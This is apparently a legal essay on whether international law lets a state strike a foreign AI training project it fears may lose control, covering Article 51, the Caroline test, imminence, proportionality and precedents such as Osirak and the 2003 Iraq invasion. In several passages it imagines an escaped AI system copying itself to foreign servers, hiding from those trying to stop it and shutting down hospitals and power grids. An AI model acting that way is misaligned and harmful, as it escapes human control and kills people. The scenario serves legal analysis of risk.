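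State A could also argue that the right of self-defense is worth little if a state may act only after it has lost the ability to defend itself. A rival with overwhelming AI might never need to use force, because other states would see that resistance was hopeless. If the Charter protects political independence, it seems perverse to make a state wait until it is too late to save its independence.

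This is a serious argument for changing the law, but it faces several difficulties under current law. Coercion without force falls under the rule against intervention, and an unlawful intervention does not by itself permit a forcible response. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression requires the use of armed force. Gaining power does not meet that definition, even if it frightens neighboring countries. Countries have gained enormous power through industry, trade and population growth, and if that were an attack, their rivals would have had a right to use force against them. Corn and Jensen's conclusion that China's AI development is very unlikely to be an armed attack is consistent with this.

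State A might answer that no historical case compares with a threat to its survival. In its 1996 nuclear weapons opinion, the International Court of Justice could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons in an extreme case of self-defense in which its survival was at stake. But the judges were discussing which weapons a state may use when it already has a right of self-defense. They did not suggest that danger to a state's survival creates that right without an armed attack.

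Hendrycks and Khoja concede that most people do not yet view building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect norms to change as security officials come to understand the danger, and customary law could change with them. Others propose changing the law by treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft, includes a clause under which self-defense "may require pre-emptive actions" against such projects. Neither the forecast nor the unsigned draft gives State A a right of self-defense today.

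Mazarr, one of Rehman's co-authors, objects mainly on strategic grounds. He regards MAIM as a threat of preventive war, and doubts that either the United States or China could know enough about the other's progress to justify starting one. He also expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, faster in some fields than in others, so that no state could gain absolute dominance at any single moment.

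Mazarr's account of gradual progress also matters to the legal argument. If he is right, there may be no day on which a research program became an attack, as there is when an invasion begins. State A could at least put a date on a sudden burst of automated research, of the kind Hendrycks and Khoja expect, but the activity would still be research.

The claim about dominance also does not fit State B, which is not trying to dominate anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja say that fully automated AI research would justifiably alarm even a country's allies, because they too would suffer if the developer lost control. This concern is closer to State A's complaint, but it is about an accident.

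### A badly run reactor or laboratory

State A's fear of losing everything to an accident in another country has some precedent in nuclear power. In 1986 the explosion at the Chernobyl reactor spread radioactive fallout over much of Europe. Governments criticized the Soviet Union for its secrecy, but none claimed to be the victim of an armed attack. Although the harm was severe and crossed many borders, it did not involve any use of force by one state against another.

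A dispute between Austria and the Czech Republic more closely resembles the one between States A and B, because the two governments disagreed about the risk of a disaster that had not happened. Austria considered the Czech nuclear plant at Temelín, near the Austrian border, unsafe, but the Czech government insisted on operating it. After negotiations, they agreed in 2000 on steps that included a review of the plant's environmental effects. Austria did not claim a right to destroy the reactor, although it sincerely feared a disaster and would have had little time to protect its people if one had begun.

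A careless pathogen laboratory would raise the same issue on a larger scale. A leak could cause a pandemic that killed more people than most wars, and the laboratory's government might be breaching a duty to prevent harm to its neighbors, but that breach would not be an armed attack. The neighbors would have a much better claim of self-defense if the laboratory were preparing a biological weapon for use against them, because they would then be facing a planned attack.

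Many AI developers are private companies, and an accident at one would be even harder to describe as a state's attack. International law does not usually attribute a company's conduct to a state just because the company operates on its territory. State A avoids this problem only because State B runs the project itself.

Unlike fallout from a reactor or a virus from a laboratory, an escaped AI system might choose its targets, hide from the people trying to stop it and change its methods when they succeed. Its victims could reasonably feel that it was attacking them. Before the system escapes, though, State A is in much the same position as Austria was with Temelín. It is worried about what may happen at a foreign facility that the host government thinks is safe.

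### When the system has already escaped

Suppose State A does nothing, and on day 100 the system escapes. Copies running on rented servers in a dozen countries begin shutting down hospitals and power stations in State A, and people die. State A no longer has to rely on a 10 percent estimate to show grave harm, but it still has to identify who is attacking it.

One answer is that State B caused the harm. On Buchan's approach, it did so if the harm would not have happened without the training run and a reasonable state would have foreseen it. Any warnings and evidence State A had sent beforehand would make it harder for State B to say that the escape was unforeseeable. Buchan also notes that the Tallinn Manual counts all reasonably foreseeable effects when deciding whether a cyber operation is grave enough to be an armed attack.

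But the manual addresses operations that a state has launched, and State B launched none. State B's own hospitals may be failing too, and most governments would probably hesitate to call a fellow victim the attacker, especially if it was doing all it could to help.

The other answer is that the AI system itself is the attacker. State A would then need a rule that allows self-defense against a non-state attacker on the territory of a country that has not attacked anyone. Some governments claim such a rule for armed groups. Under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, a state that has suffered an armed attack by a group based abroad may use force against the group there, without the host government's consent, if that government will not or cannot deal with the threat.

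Isabelle Terranova, in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (2023), traces the doctrine partly to the law of neutrality. A neutral country must prevent warring states from using its territory as a base, and if it fails, the other side may act there. Neutrality law applies to wars between states, so it does not directly justify force against an armed group. But governments have relied on similar reasoning for decades. Turkey did so in 1996 over attacks from northern Iraq, a region the Iraqi government did not control.

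The doctrine attracted most attention when the United States and its partners began bombing the Islamic State group in Syria in 2014. The United States told the UN that Syria's government "cannot and will not confront these safe havens effectively itself". Britain, Germany, Canada and several other states made the same argument. Belgium argued more narrowly that the group occupied territory Syria no longer effectively controlled. Syria replied that its critics were distorting Article 51, and Venezuela, Ecuador and Cuba supported Syria. Russia had used the doctrine's language about Chechen fighters in Georgia in 2002, but in 2014 it insisted on Syria's consent or a Security Council mandate.

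Terranova cites a survey in which ten states had expressly endorsed the doctrine and three had done so by implication, which is little support for a rule binding nearly 200 states. The International Court of Justice has not endorsed it. In a 2004 advisory opinion the court described Article 51 as covering an armed attack by one state against another, and in 2005 it left open whether the article also covers large-scale attacks by irregular forces.

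Terranova discusses AI as a weapon that armed groups might use. Applying the doctrine to an AI system acting on its own behalf would stretch it further. In State A's favor, Article 51 does not specify who must carry out an armed attack, and the people in State A's hospitals are in the same danger whether the attacker is a militia or an AI system. A system that selects targets and keeps fighting when people resist is also dangerous in many of the same ways as an armed group.

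However, the armed groups in these cases consisted of people who could form intentions, negotiate and surrender. The law normally treats a machine as something a person or state uses. If nobody is using it, the harm might legally resemble a fire spreading across a border, in which case State A would need a justification other than self-defense.

In a real emergency, the objection about machines would probably carry little weight. Governments that accepted strikes on the Islamic State group would have little reason to insist that State A let its patients die because their attacker was software. Belgium's narrower argument would fit badly, however, because State B would still control its territory despite losing control of the system. The doctrine's critics could reject State A's claim without deciding what an AI system is.

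The word "unable" would cause more trouble. Terranova fears that poor countries will often be unable to stop AI attacks from their territory, and that the doctrine will leave them open to foreign strikes through no fault of their own. She would therefore allow force only against unwilling states. Under her proposal, State A could not strike a country that had lost control of an AI system and was trying but failing to shut it down. But if inability remains a ground for force, an escaped system with copies in a dozen countries could expose all twelve to attack, including rich ones. Before striking any of them, State A would have to show that peaceful measures there, such as asking the server's owner to disconnect it, would not work.

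None of this helps State A during the 30 days before the training run starts, because the doctrine presupposes an armed attack by a group based abroad. Even after the escape, the doctrine may not justify bombing State B's data center. If the system still depends on the computers there, destroying them could stop the harm. If the copies abroad can run without them, destroying the data center would only punish State B, which self-defense does not permit. The missile would be most useful before the system escaped, when State A could cite only a predicted disaster.

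## How close must the danger be before a state may act first?

To strike before the training run has harmed anyone, State A would have to claim a right of anticipatory self-defense, the right to use force against an attack that is imminent but has not begun. Many governments deny that this right exists, and those that accept it disagree about what "imminent" means. Lawyers on both sides still argue about the Caroline, a steamboat that British forces burned in 1837.

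### The *Caroline* affair

Britain ruled Canada in 1837 and was fighting a rebellion there. In December an armed group that included many Americans occupied Navy Island, on the Canadian side of the Niagara River, and the American steamer *Caroline* carried men and weapons to them from the New York shore. Colonel McNab, the local British commander, decided to destroy the steamer. Kearley's *Raising the Caroline* recounts that he had planned to do so at Navy Island, on British territory, but the steamer had returned to New York by nightfall on 29 December. His men crossed the river anyway, set the boat on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls. At least one American died.

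The United States demanded redress, and Henry Fox, the British minister in Washington, replied that Britain had acted from the necessity of self-defense. The quarrel had cooled by November 1840, when New York arrested a British subject, Alexander McLeod, and charged him with murder for his alleged part in the raid. *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense* (Waxman, 2018) reports that in the fall of 1841 an American general put the chance of war with Britain at 50 percent, an estimate that may have been too high. A jury acquitted McLeod.

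Daniel Webster, the new US Secretary of State, set out his view of the law in a letter to Fox in April 1841. He repeated it in July 1842 to Lord Ashburton, whom Britain had sent to settle its disputes with the United States. He wrote that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It also had to show that its men had done "nothing unreasonable or excessive". This meant proving that warning the people on board was impracticable or would have been useless, that the raiders could not have waited for daylight or tried to separate the innocent from the guilty, and that seizing the boat would not have been enough.

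Ashburton answered the next day that the two governments were "perfectly agreed as to the general principles of international law", and he used Webster's formula himself. But he maintained that the raid met its conditions, which Webster denied. States A and B could likewise agree on the definition of imminence and disagree about whether the training run satisfies it.

The affair is an odd basis for a rule about attacks that have not begun. The rebels had been shelling the Canadian mainland for weeks before the raid, as Waxman notes in a review of a history by the Canadian law professor Craig Forcese, so the British were weakening an attack already under way. Green lists other doubts in *Docking the Caroline*. Webster's conditions were stricter than the practice of the time. Britain had bombarded Copenhagen in 1807 because it feared Napoleon would launch an attack from Denmark, and the United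 States had invaded Spanish Florida in 1817. An exchange of letters between two governments also cannot bind all the others. Green concludes that the formula is not customary law today, though it remains a useful guide, and that the question is what states have accepted since 1945. An early sign of acceptance came in 1946, when the Nuremberg tribunal relied on the formula to reject Germany's claim that it had invaded Norway to prevent an Allied landing.

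Kearley argues that Webster meant his conditions to apply only to force used in the territory of a state that had broken no obligation to the attacker. Webster's main concern was the territory of "a power at peace". This reading does not help State A, because State B is also at peace and has done State A no legal wrong, unless State A can identify a duty that the project breaches.

### Two readings of Article 51

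The dispute over Article 51 is about two of its phrases, "inherent right" and "if an armed attack occurs". On the literal reading, a state may use force only once an attack has started, but it need not wait for the damage, so it may shoot at missiles already in flight. Supporters of this reading argue that the drafters wanted to leave decisions about force to the Security Council wherever possible, and that the second phrase would be pointless if states could continue to use force without an armed attack.

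On the other reading, "inherent" refers to the right states already had under customary law, which included preventing an imminent attack, and the Charter left that right intact. Supporters of this reading add that no government would wait for an attack it could prevent. Michael Schmitt calls it absurd to make a state "take the first hit". Kevin Jon Heller replies in Opinio Juris' *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law* (2025) that he sympathizes, but that an absurd rule can still be the law.

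The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 states that includes India, Indonesia, Iran and South Africa, is the largest bloc that reads Article 51 of the UN Charter literally. In 2019 its ministers declared that the article "is restrictive and should not be re-written or re-interpreted", and they condemned the doctrine of "pre-emptive attack". The United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Israel all claim a right to act before an attack begins. The International Court of Justice did not rule on whether such a right exists in 1986 or 2005, because neither case required it to.

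Heller takes the ministers' statement to mean that 120 states require an attack to be in progress. The statement is strong evidence against force aimed at distant threats. But the passages he quotes do not mention imminence, and some of the 120 governments might tolerate a strike on a missile crew about to launch. The law is therefore unsettled for attacks minutes or hours away, whereas State A's disaster is weeks or months away.

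### What "imminent" could mean

Webster's formula, read strictly, sets a time limit. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, thinks that if customary law permits anticipatory self-defense, the attack must be unavoidable and so close that there is no time to try anything else. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook on the use of force, gives the example of an enemy about to launch missiles.

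Schmitt instead judges imminence by whether the defender is about to lose its opportunity to stop the attack. Suppose a hostile government has ordered its submarines to attack in three weeks, and they leave port tomorrow, after which nobody can find them. Under the strict test the victim must let them go, but Schmitt would allow it to strike today because this is its "last possible window of opportunity". He requires that the attack is "almost certainly going to occur" and that the attacker has "irrevocably committed itself". Writing about Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, he listed three elements: the adversary is able to attack, it has decided to attack, and the defender will lose its chance of an effective defense unless it acts now.

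In 2025, assessing Israel's strikes on Iran, Schmitt relaxed the first element. Given the danger of nuclear weapons, he considered it reasonable to treat that element as met if the adversary was likely to acquire the ability to attack soon. Heller objects that nobody knows whether "near-term" acquisition means within a week or within a year, or how likely it must be. He also asks whether a state with weak bombs may strike earlier than one with powerful bombs, since its window for effective action closes sooner. By his count, only the United Kingdom, the United States, Australia and probably Israel have supported a last-window test, far too few to make customary law.

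Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published a list of principles in 2012 that treats imminence as a judgment about all the circumstances. He named five factors:

- how immediate the threat is, and what kind of threat it is
- how probable the attack is
- whether it belongs to a continuing pattern of armed activity
- how much harm it would do
- whether the defender will have another chance to act effectively with less harm to bystanders

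A state need not know exactly where an attack will occur or what form it will take, provided it has a reasonable and objective basis for concluding that one is imminent. The United States adopted Bethlehem's factors in a 2016 report on its use of force, and the attorneys general of the United Kingdom and Australia endorsed them in 2017. Bethlehem was writing about terrorist groups, which attack repeatedly and give little warning, but others have since applied his factors to states. An article in *JUSTICE*, a journal of Jewish lawyers and jurists, uses them to defend strikes meant to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon.

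O'Meara (2022), in *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against 'imminent' armed attacks*, doubts that this flexible approach is customary law yet. He argues that it turns imminence into another name for the last-resort requirement, since the test becomes whether force is the only reasonable way to stop the attack. He thinks the approach is less dangerous than its critics fear, because it still requires a "positively identified future armed attack".

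The US National Security Strategy of 2002 did not require an attack to be imminent. It claimed a right to act against terrorists, hostile states and weapons of mass destruction "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place" of the attack. Force used on this basis is called preventive, and O'Meara finds that scholars almost universally denounce it, that most states reject it, and that by 2016 even the United States seemed to have returned to requiring imminence. In 2004 the British attorney general told Parliament that the law allows force against an imminent attack but not against a more remote threat.

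Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official when the 2002 strategy appeared, makes the American argument again in *“Imminence” Is the Wrong Standard for Iran* (2026). He argues that insisting on imminence would make international law irrelevant. His main example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy imposed a naval quarantine without waiting for the Soviet missiles to be fueled and ready. Feith asks whether anyone thinks Kennedy should have waited. But Kennedy stopped ships rather than bombing the missile sites, and his lawyers deliberately avoided claiming self-defense, relying instead on a resolution of the Organization of American States. The crisis shows that a government can respond early to a grave danger without claiming a right to bomb first.

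In 2004, a panel of senior statesmen and officials appointed by the UN Secretary-General responded to the 2002 strategy. It accepted that a state may act alone against an imminent attack if nothing else would deflect it and the response is proportionate. For threats that are not imminent, such as a hostile state acquiring the means to make nuclear weapons, it said that a government should take its evidence to the Security Council, which can authorize preventive action. If the Council refuses, it reasoned, there is by definition still time for persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment. The panel rejected unilateral preventive force because "allowing one to so act is to allow all."

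### State A on day 0, day 30 and day 210

The training run starts on day 30 and ends on day 210, counting from State A's first deliberations. On the actual facts, State A fails every one of these tests that requires an armed attack, because it fears an accident and State B plans no attack. To see what timing adds, suppose that a loss-of-control disaster would count as an armed attack by State B, and that State A still puts the probability of such a disaster at 10 percent.

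| Standard | Day 0 | Day 30 | Day 210 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 51, read literally | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful unless the system has begun to attack |
| *Caroline*, read strictly | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful unless an attack is unavoidable and moments away |
| Last window of opportunity | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful, because the attack is not almost certain |
| Bethlehem's factors | Unlawful | Very weak claim | Weak claim |
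| 2002 US strategy | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| UN panel of 2004 | Needs the Security Council | Needs the Security Council | Needs the Security Council unless the attack is imminent |

Day 0 is the easiest case because no model exists and State A has at least a month to negotiate. Only the 2002 strategy might permit a strike, but it was written to address the "hostile acts" of adversaries, and State B is not hostile.

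The start of training on day 30 does not settle when State A's last window to act closes. State A could argue that it closes then, because State B will begin saving copies of the model and could move them elsewhere. State B could answer that an unfinished model is not yet dangerous and needs another large data center to complete it, so a strike would remain effective until about day 209. Both arguments are reasonable, but their closing dates are about 180 days apart, which is the kind of uncertainty Heller complains of.

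On day 210 State B has a finished model that it can copy within hours, so State A's opportunity to act may be disappearing. Bethlehem's factors help State A most here, because the possible harm is enormous and a later strike might be useless. But State B has no record of armed attacks, and it is hard to call a disaster imminent when there is a 90 percent chance that it will never happen. Under Schmitt's original test, State A's claim fails because State B has committed itself only to finishing its model.

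Different facts could change these results. Suppose that on day 209 State B's engineers report that the system has broken into the software controlling foreign power grids and scheduled a shutdown for the next morning, and that State B cannot stop it. The harm would be near and very likely. Under the strict reading of *Caroline*, State A could plausibly say that it had no time left, but it would still have to show that the system's conduct was an armed attack against which it could use force in State B.

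### Proposals to recast the test for new technology

In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, Grimal and Pollard make the boldest proposal for letting states act earlier. In their example, a state detects a threat in 2021 that may not materialize until 2029. Under current law, force is not yet a last resort, because eight years remain to try other measures. Grimal and Pollard would let an advanced AI system predict events and apply the last-resort requirement as of 2029. If the system finds in 2021 that no peaceful measure will work by then, and that acting sooner will cause less harm, it could lawfully authorize force at once.

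They compare this to a chess engine, which calculates the middle game and endgame before choosing an opening move. They cite a US general who said in July 2021 that the Pentagon was using AI to predict behavior days ahead, and they expect such forecasts to reach further ahead. They call their conclusion controversial and acknowledge that the law does not generally permit this now.

The proposal is weakest in its comparison with chess. Chess players see the whole board and the rules stay fixed, whereas a government can change its leaders, sign a treaty or abandon a project in eight years, perhaps because it has learned of the forecast. A strike would also make the prediction impossible to check, since nobody could observe what would have happened in 2029 without it. Roscini doubts that necessity and proportionality, which depend heavily on context, can be put into computer code at all.

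In State A's case, better forecasting could reproduce the disagreement. Its system might predict a disaster with 10 percent probability while State B's system predicted one with 0.1 percent, and each government would trust its own. Grimal and Pollard also limit their proposal to threats of a grave use of force, and even a perfect forecast that State B would lose control of its model would not show that State B would attack.

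In *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, Lubin argues that the law should also govern just preparation for war, which is what the Latin phrase refers to, but would not let states use force any earlier. Lubin argues that existing rules concentrate on starting and fighting wars and neglect the peacetime decisions that shape them. In one example, engineers train a fleet of armed drones on data from battles in open countryside. When an army later uses the drones in a city, they flag people repairing rooftop antennas as threats, and commanders receive more alerts than they can check. Civilians die because of a mistake made years earlier, during training. Lubin would regulate such preparations through new treaties or the interpretation of existing ones.

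If State B were building a military system, rules like these might let State A object on day 0 to how State B was training it, without having to show that an attack was near. But Lubin does not propose a looser imminence test, and if a state broke a rule on preparation, that alone would not give other states the right to bomb it. The proposal also covers only preparations for war, so it would not apply to a civilian project, however reckless. Lubin acknowledges that the term has no firmly established meaning. Governments that closely guard their weapons programs would also have reason to resist outside scrutiny.

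### Can enormous harm make up for low probability?

State A's best argument is that the size of the disaster should affect how long it has to wait before using force. Dapo Akande and Thomas Liefländer, quoted in Just Security, defend a version of this argument. They say that if a threat is "sufficiently probable and severe", its distance in time should not by itself rule out force, because a state might otherwise have to give up its only chance to prevent a catastrophe.

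Waiting does add risk. Suppose half of State A's 10 percent is the risk that the system escapes during training, spread evenly over the 180 days. The chance of escape is then about 1 in 3,600 each day. If the disaster would kill 80 million people, one more day of talks adds about 22,000 expected deaths. It would seem wrong for a rule to let a navy act first to prevent the loss of one ship tomorrow, but never let a state act first against this much larger expected loss.

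Akande and Liefländer let severity make up for distance in time, but they do not say that it can make up for a low probability. State A needs it to do both. The 2002 US National Security Strategy came closer to supporting this, since it said that the greater the threat, the greater the risk of inaction. The simplest version of the argument is to multiply the probability of the harm by its size. State A's figures give 8 million expected deaths, the same number as an attack that was certain to kill 8 million people, and a state facing such an attack could surely lawfully defend itself.

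This arithmetic would justify too many strikes. If the disaster would kill all 8 billion people on Earth, State B's own estimate of 0.1 percent still gives 8 million expected deaths, so State A could bomb the data center even if it accepted that estimate. The larger the imagined disaster, the less the evidence would matter, and a government could justify almost any strike by describing a terrible enough outcome.

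Other countries could use the same reasoning. Suppose a government sees a 1 percent chance that a rival's nuclear arsenal will cause an accidental war in the next decade, and thinks such a war would kill 500 million people. The expected toll is 5 million, so the government could attack the arsenal. A government that saw a 1 in 1,000 chance of a pandemic killing 20 million people could bomb a foreign pathogen laboratory to prevent 20,000 expected deaths. State B could also destroy State A's missiles first if it thought that State A's planned strike might start a nuclear war. Each of these strikes would create new dangers, which would justify further strikes on the same reasoning.

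The older authorities did not accept a less immediate danger because the possible harm was greater. Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist whom Roscini quotes, allowed defensive war only when the danger is "immediate and certain, not when it is merely assumed". O'Meara is willing to define imminence flexibly but still excludes force against latent threats, however grave. Bethlehem treats the scale of the harm as only one of five factors.

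It seems reasonable to consider how grave an attack would be once there is good evidence that it is coming. A state expecting a nuclear strike should not have to wait as long as one expecting a border raid, because a mistake in timing would harm it far more. But the gravity of a possible attack is not evidence that someone is going to attack. Self-defense therefore does not cover disasters that are enormous, unlikely and unintended, and a rule that makes governments accept a 10 percent chance of 80 million deaths is hard to defend morally. The UN panel said the Security Council should deal with such dangers, but State B or an ally may have a veto there.

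### Force as a last resort

Even if the attack were imminent, State A could use force only if no peaceful means would be enough. Roscini lists negotiation, economic sanctions, law enforcement and cyber defenses short of force among the alternatives that a state must consider. The state does not have to try each of them first if it could reasonably expect them to fail. When an attack is already under way, lawyers presume that peaceful measures are inadequate, but before an attack begins, the state has to show that they are.

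On day 0 State A could show State B its evidence, propose that outside experts test the model at intervals during the run, or ask State B to disconnect the data center from the internet until the tests are complete. It could also restrict exports of chips and spare parts, recruit other governments to apply pressure, and go to the Security Council. Some of these steps may work even though State B insists the project is safe. A government that refuses to cancel a project it considers safe may still accept inspections to reassure its neighbors, as the Czech government accepted a review of the plant at Temelín.

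State A should at least complain. In the Oil Platforms case, the International Court of Justice took the United States' failure to protest to Iran about military activity on the platforms it later destroyed as a sign that the attacks on them had not been necessary. A government that says nothing for 209 days and then declares that it has run out of time will have trouble explaining its silence.

By day 210 State A may have tried everything else, which would make its claim to be acting as a last resort much stronger. But it also has to show that force would work. If State B has stored copies of the finished model in other cities, destroying the data center would not remove the danger. If the strike only delayed the project by a year, State A would have to explain why that delay justified a missile attack and what it would do when State B rebuilt, perhaps deeper underground and less willing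 to accept inspectors.

### Proportionality in a nuclear-armed state

Some lawyers read the proportionality requirement to mean that the defender's force must roughly match the scale of the attack. The International Court of Justice seemed to reason this way when it found that destroying two Iranian frigates and other vessels and aircraft was a disproportionate response to a mine that had damaged one American warship without killing anyone. Roscini and most scholars prefer a second reading, which lets the defender use the force it needs to stop the attack, even if that is more than the attacker used. The size of the response is then evidence of whether the defender has gone beyond defense into punishment.

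If proportionality means that the force must match the attack, State A has nothing to compare its missile strike with, because the training run has not hurt anybody. If it means using only the force needed, State A may do only what will stop the run. It could not bomb every data center in State B, kill the scientists or try to overthrow the government, and it could not destroy the building if cutting its power supply would stop the run for long enough.

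The data center may also serve civilians. Suppose it holds patient records for a hundred hospitals and dispatches ambulances for a city of three million people. Destroying it could kill patients within hours. State A would have to look for a way to stop the training run that left those services working, such as a cyber operation confined to the AI chips. A missile would be hard to justify if such an operation was available.

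Any strike must also comply with the law on conduct in war. Roscini notes that the law of self-defense may exceptionally permit a state to strike a civilian object if that is essential to repel an attack, but that the law on conduct in war still forbids it. A data center that only trains a civilian model and stores hospital records is a civilian object. State A's strike on it could therefore be justified as self-defense and still be unlawful. If State B's armed forces also used the building, State A might be allowed to attack it, but not if the expected harm to civilians was excessive compared with the military advantage.

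State A's strike could start a nuclear war, because State B has nuclear weapons and its commanders would have minutes to decide whether the incoming missile was nuclear. Scholars usually assess proportionality by the duration and area of the response, the choice of targets and weapons, and the damage it causes. Retaliation does not fit easily among these factors, since State B would decide for itself whether to retaliate, and a rule that counted it would protect nuclear powers better than other states. But if State A justifies its strike by expected deaths, it must also count the risk of nuclear war. If such a war would kill 500 million people, even a 1.6 percent chance of starting one would add 8 million expected deaths, as many as State A expects to prevent if the strike removes all danger from the AI project.

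Webster's letter suggests some precautions. State A could warn the people in the building, tell State B that the missile carries a conventional warhead, and give the hospitals time to move their records. On day 0 such a warning would do little to weaken the strike, because there is no model yet to save. On day 210 it would give State B time to copy the model to another city, which would defeat the purpose of the strike. So as State A's claim that the danger is imminent gets stronger, a strike that limits harm to civilians becomes harder to carry out.

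## How have states judged strikes on feared weapons programs?

No government has yet attacked a foreign AI project because it considered the project too dangerous. The closest precedents are actions against feared weapons programs, most of them nuclear. They matter to State A because customary law develops from what governments do and how other governments respond.

| Case | Attacker's main legal ground | Security Council's response |
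|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | Approval by a regional organization | Debate without a vote |
| Iraq, 1981 | Self-defense | Unanimous condemnation of the attack |
| Iraq, 2003 | Earlier Council resolutions | Neither authorization nor condemnation |
| Syria, 2007 | None | None |
| Iran, June 2025 | Self-defense | Debate without a resolution |
| Iran, from February 2026 | Self-defense in a continuing conflict | Condemnation of Iran's attacks on its neighbors |

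### The quarantine of Cuba, 1962

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed launch sites for Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Soviet Union said it was sending only defensive weapons, and Cuba, which American-backed exiles had invaded the year before, claimed a right to arm itself. No international inspectors were on the island. President Kennedy ordered the navy to turn back ships carrying weapons to Cuba. According to the historian Jonathan Colman, American officials argued that this "quarantine" fell short of a traditional blockade and so did not imply a state of war, but some observers found this argument hard to accept.

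Kennedy's advisers considered using anticipatory self-defense to justify air strikes on the missile sites in Cuba. Abram Chayes, then the State Department's legal adviser, later wrote in a memoir that making such a claim meant not taking the law seriously. According to Just Security's *International Law Was Key to Solving the Cold War’s Greatest Crisis*, he distinguished between placing threatening weapons near a country and directly threatening to use them. He also warned that such a broad theory would make a state's decision to use force "unreviewable", because nobody could measure it against an objective standard. State A's 10 percent estimate raises the same problem.

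Washington turned instead to the Organization of American States (OAS). The Rio Treaty, a regional defense pact, allowed members to agree on measures against dangers short of an armed attack. On 23 October they recommended, with no votes against, that governments use armed force if necessary to stop the missile shipments. But the UN Charter forbids regional bodies to take enforcement action without the Security Council's authorization. American lawyers answered that a recommendation is not enforcement because it compels nobody, and that the Council had in any case let the quarantine proceed. The Council's inaction was weak evidence of approval, however, because either superpower could veto a resolution.

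Sweden protested against the quarantine, and American scholars disagreed about its legality. Quincy Wright concluded that it was not lawful self-defense, but Myres McDougal disputed this in *The Soviet-Cuban Quarantine and Self-Defense*. The case is therefore poor support for a right to strike early.

### Israel's strike on Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nearly finished French-built reactor near Baghdad. Israel believed Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs for use against Israeli cities. It also argued that it had to act before the reactor started up, because bombing a working reactor could spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad. On this argument, Israel's opportunity was closing because a later strike would harm more civilians, even though an Iraqi nuclear attack was still years away.

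Iraq said the reactor was for peaceful research. The country had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's head defended its inspections in Iraq. Israel, which had not joined the treaty, doubted that they would catch a state determined to cheat.

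Israel claimed self-defense, but no member of the Security Council accepted the claim. On 19 June the Council adopted *Resolution 487* (1981) by 15 votes to none, with the United States in favor. It strongly condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter. In the preamble, it noted that Iraq had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities and that the IAEA had testified that these were applied satisfactorily. The Council considered Iraq entitled to redress and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to inspection, but it imposed no sanctions.

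Iraq's acceptance of inspections clearly counted in its favor, but it is less clear whether the Council would have condemned a strike on a hidden reactor. The United States gave two explanations with different implications. In one, quoted by former State Department lawyer Brian Finucane in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, the United States saw no evidence that Iraq was planning an attack and said that the capacity to injure or even destroy another state is not a sufficient reason to use force. On that reasoning, even an uninspected bomb factory would not have justified the strike. But Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador, told the Council that her government's judgment rested solely on Israel's failure to exhaust peaceful means. That explanation leaves open the possibility that a strike would be lawful after diplomacy has failed.

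After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret nuclear weapons program. Defenders of Israel's 1981 strike took this as proof that the inspectors had trusted Iraq too much at the time. But most of the program came after the strike, and historians disagree about whether the bombing slowed Iraq down or made it try harder.

### The invasion of Iraq, 2003

The United States and Britain believed in 2003 that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and trying to revive its nuclear program. Iraq had declared in December 2002 that it had no such weapons. UN inspectors, who had returned in November after a four-year absence, found no stockpiles. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA reported no evidence of a revived nuclear program. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, said the remaining work would take months, but the invasion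 began less than two weeks later.

The 2002 US National Security Strategy claimed a right to use preventive force, but Finucane points out in Just Security that the United States did not use this as its legal basis for invading Iraq. It argued instead that the Security Council had already authorized force. In 1990 the Council had permitted states to drive Iraq out of Kuwait by force, and the 1991 ceasefire required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs. In November 2002 the Council found Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations and gave it a final chance to comply. The United States argued that if Iraq failed to comply, the breach ended the ceasefire and revived the 1990 permission.

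Britain relied on the same resolutions but disagreed with the United States about who could decide that Iraq had failed to comply. The United States held that a breach was an objective fact that any government could assess for itself. Lord Goldsmith, the British attorney general, advised the prime minister in confidence on 7 March that the Council had to make that assessment, and that he knew of no other state that shared the American view. He thought that a further resolution would be the safest course, though a reasonable case for force could be made without one. He also rejected any right to use force against a danger that was not imminent. Ten days later he told Parliament that the existing resolutions were enough, without mentioning his doubts.

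This disagreement resembles the one between States A and B. Even though the Council had set the rules and sent inspectors, two allies could not agree on whether a single government was entitled to declare the rules broken. State A could not make even the contested American argument, because it has no resolution to revive.

France, Russia and Germany opposed the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and its supporters withdrew a draft Security Council resolution that they could not get adopted. The Council did not condemn the invasion, but the United States and Britain could have vetoed any condemnation. In May 2003 it recognized the two countries as occupying powers without endorsing the invasion. Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, called the war illegal in 2004. Later that year the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported that Iraq had destroyed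 its chemical weapons stockpile in 1991, but that Saddam Hussein hoped to resume production once sanctions ended.

The formal legal argument rested on Iraq's failure to cooperate fully with the inspectors, so the missing weapons did not by themselves defeat it. But they made later claims based on secret intelligence much harder to believe. State A would be asking others to trust its forecast of how an unfinished AI model will behave, after two governments with large intelligence services had been wrong about physical stockpiles.

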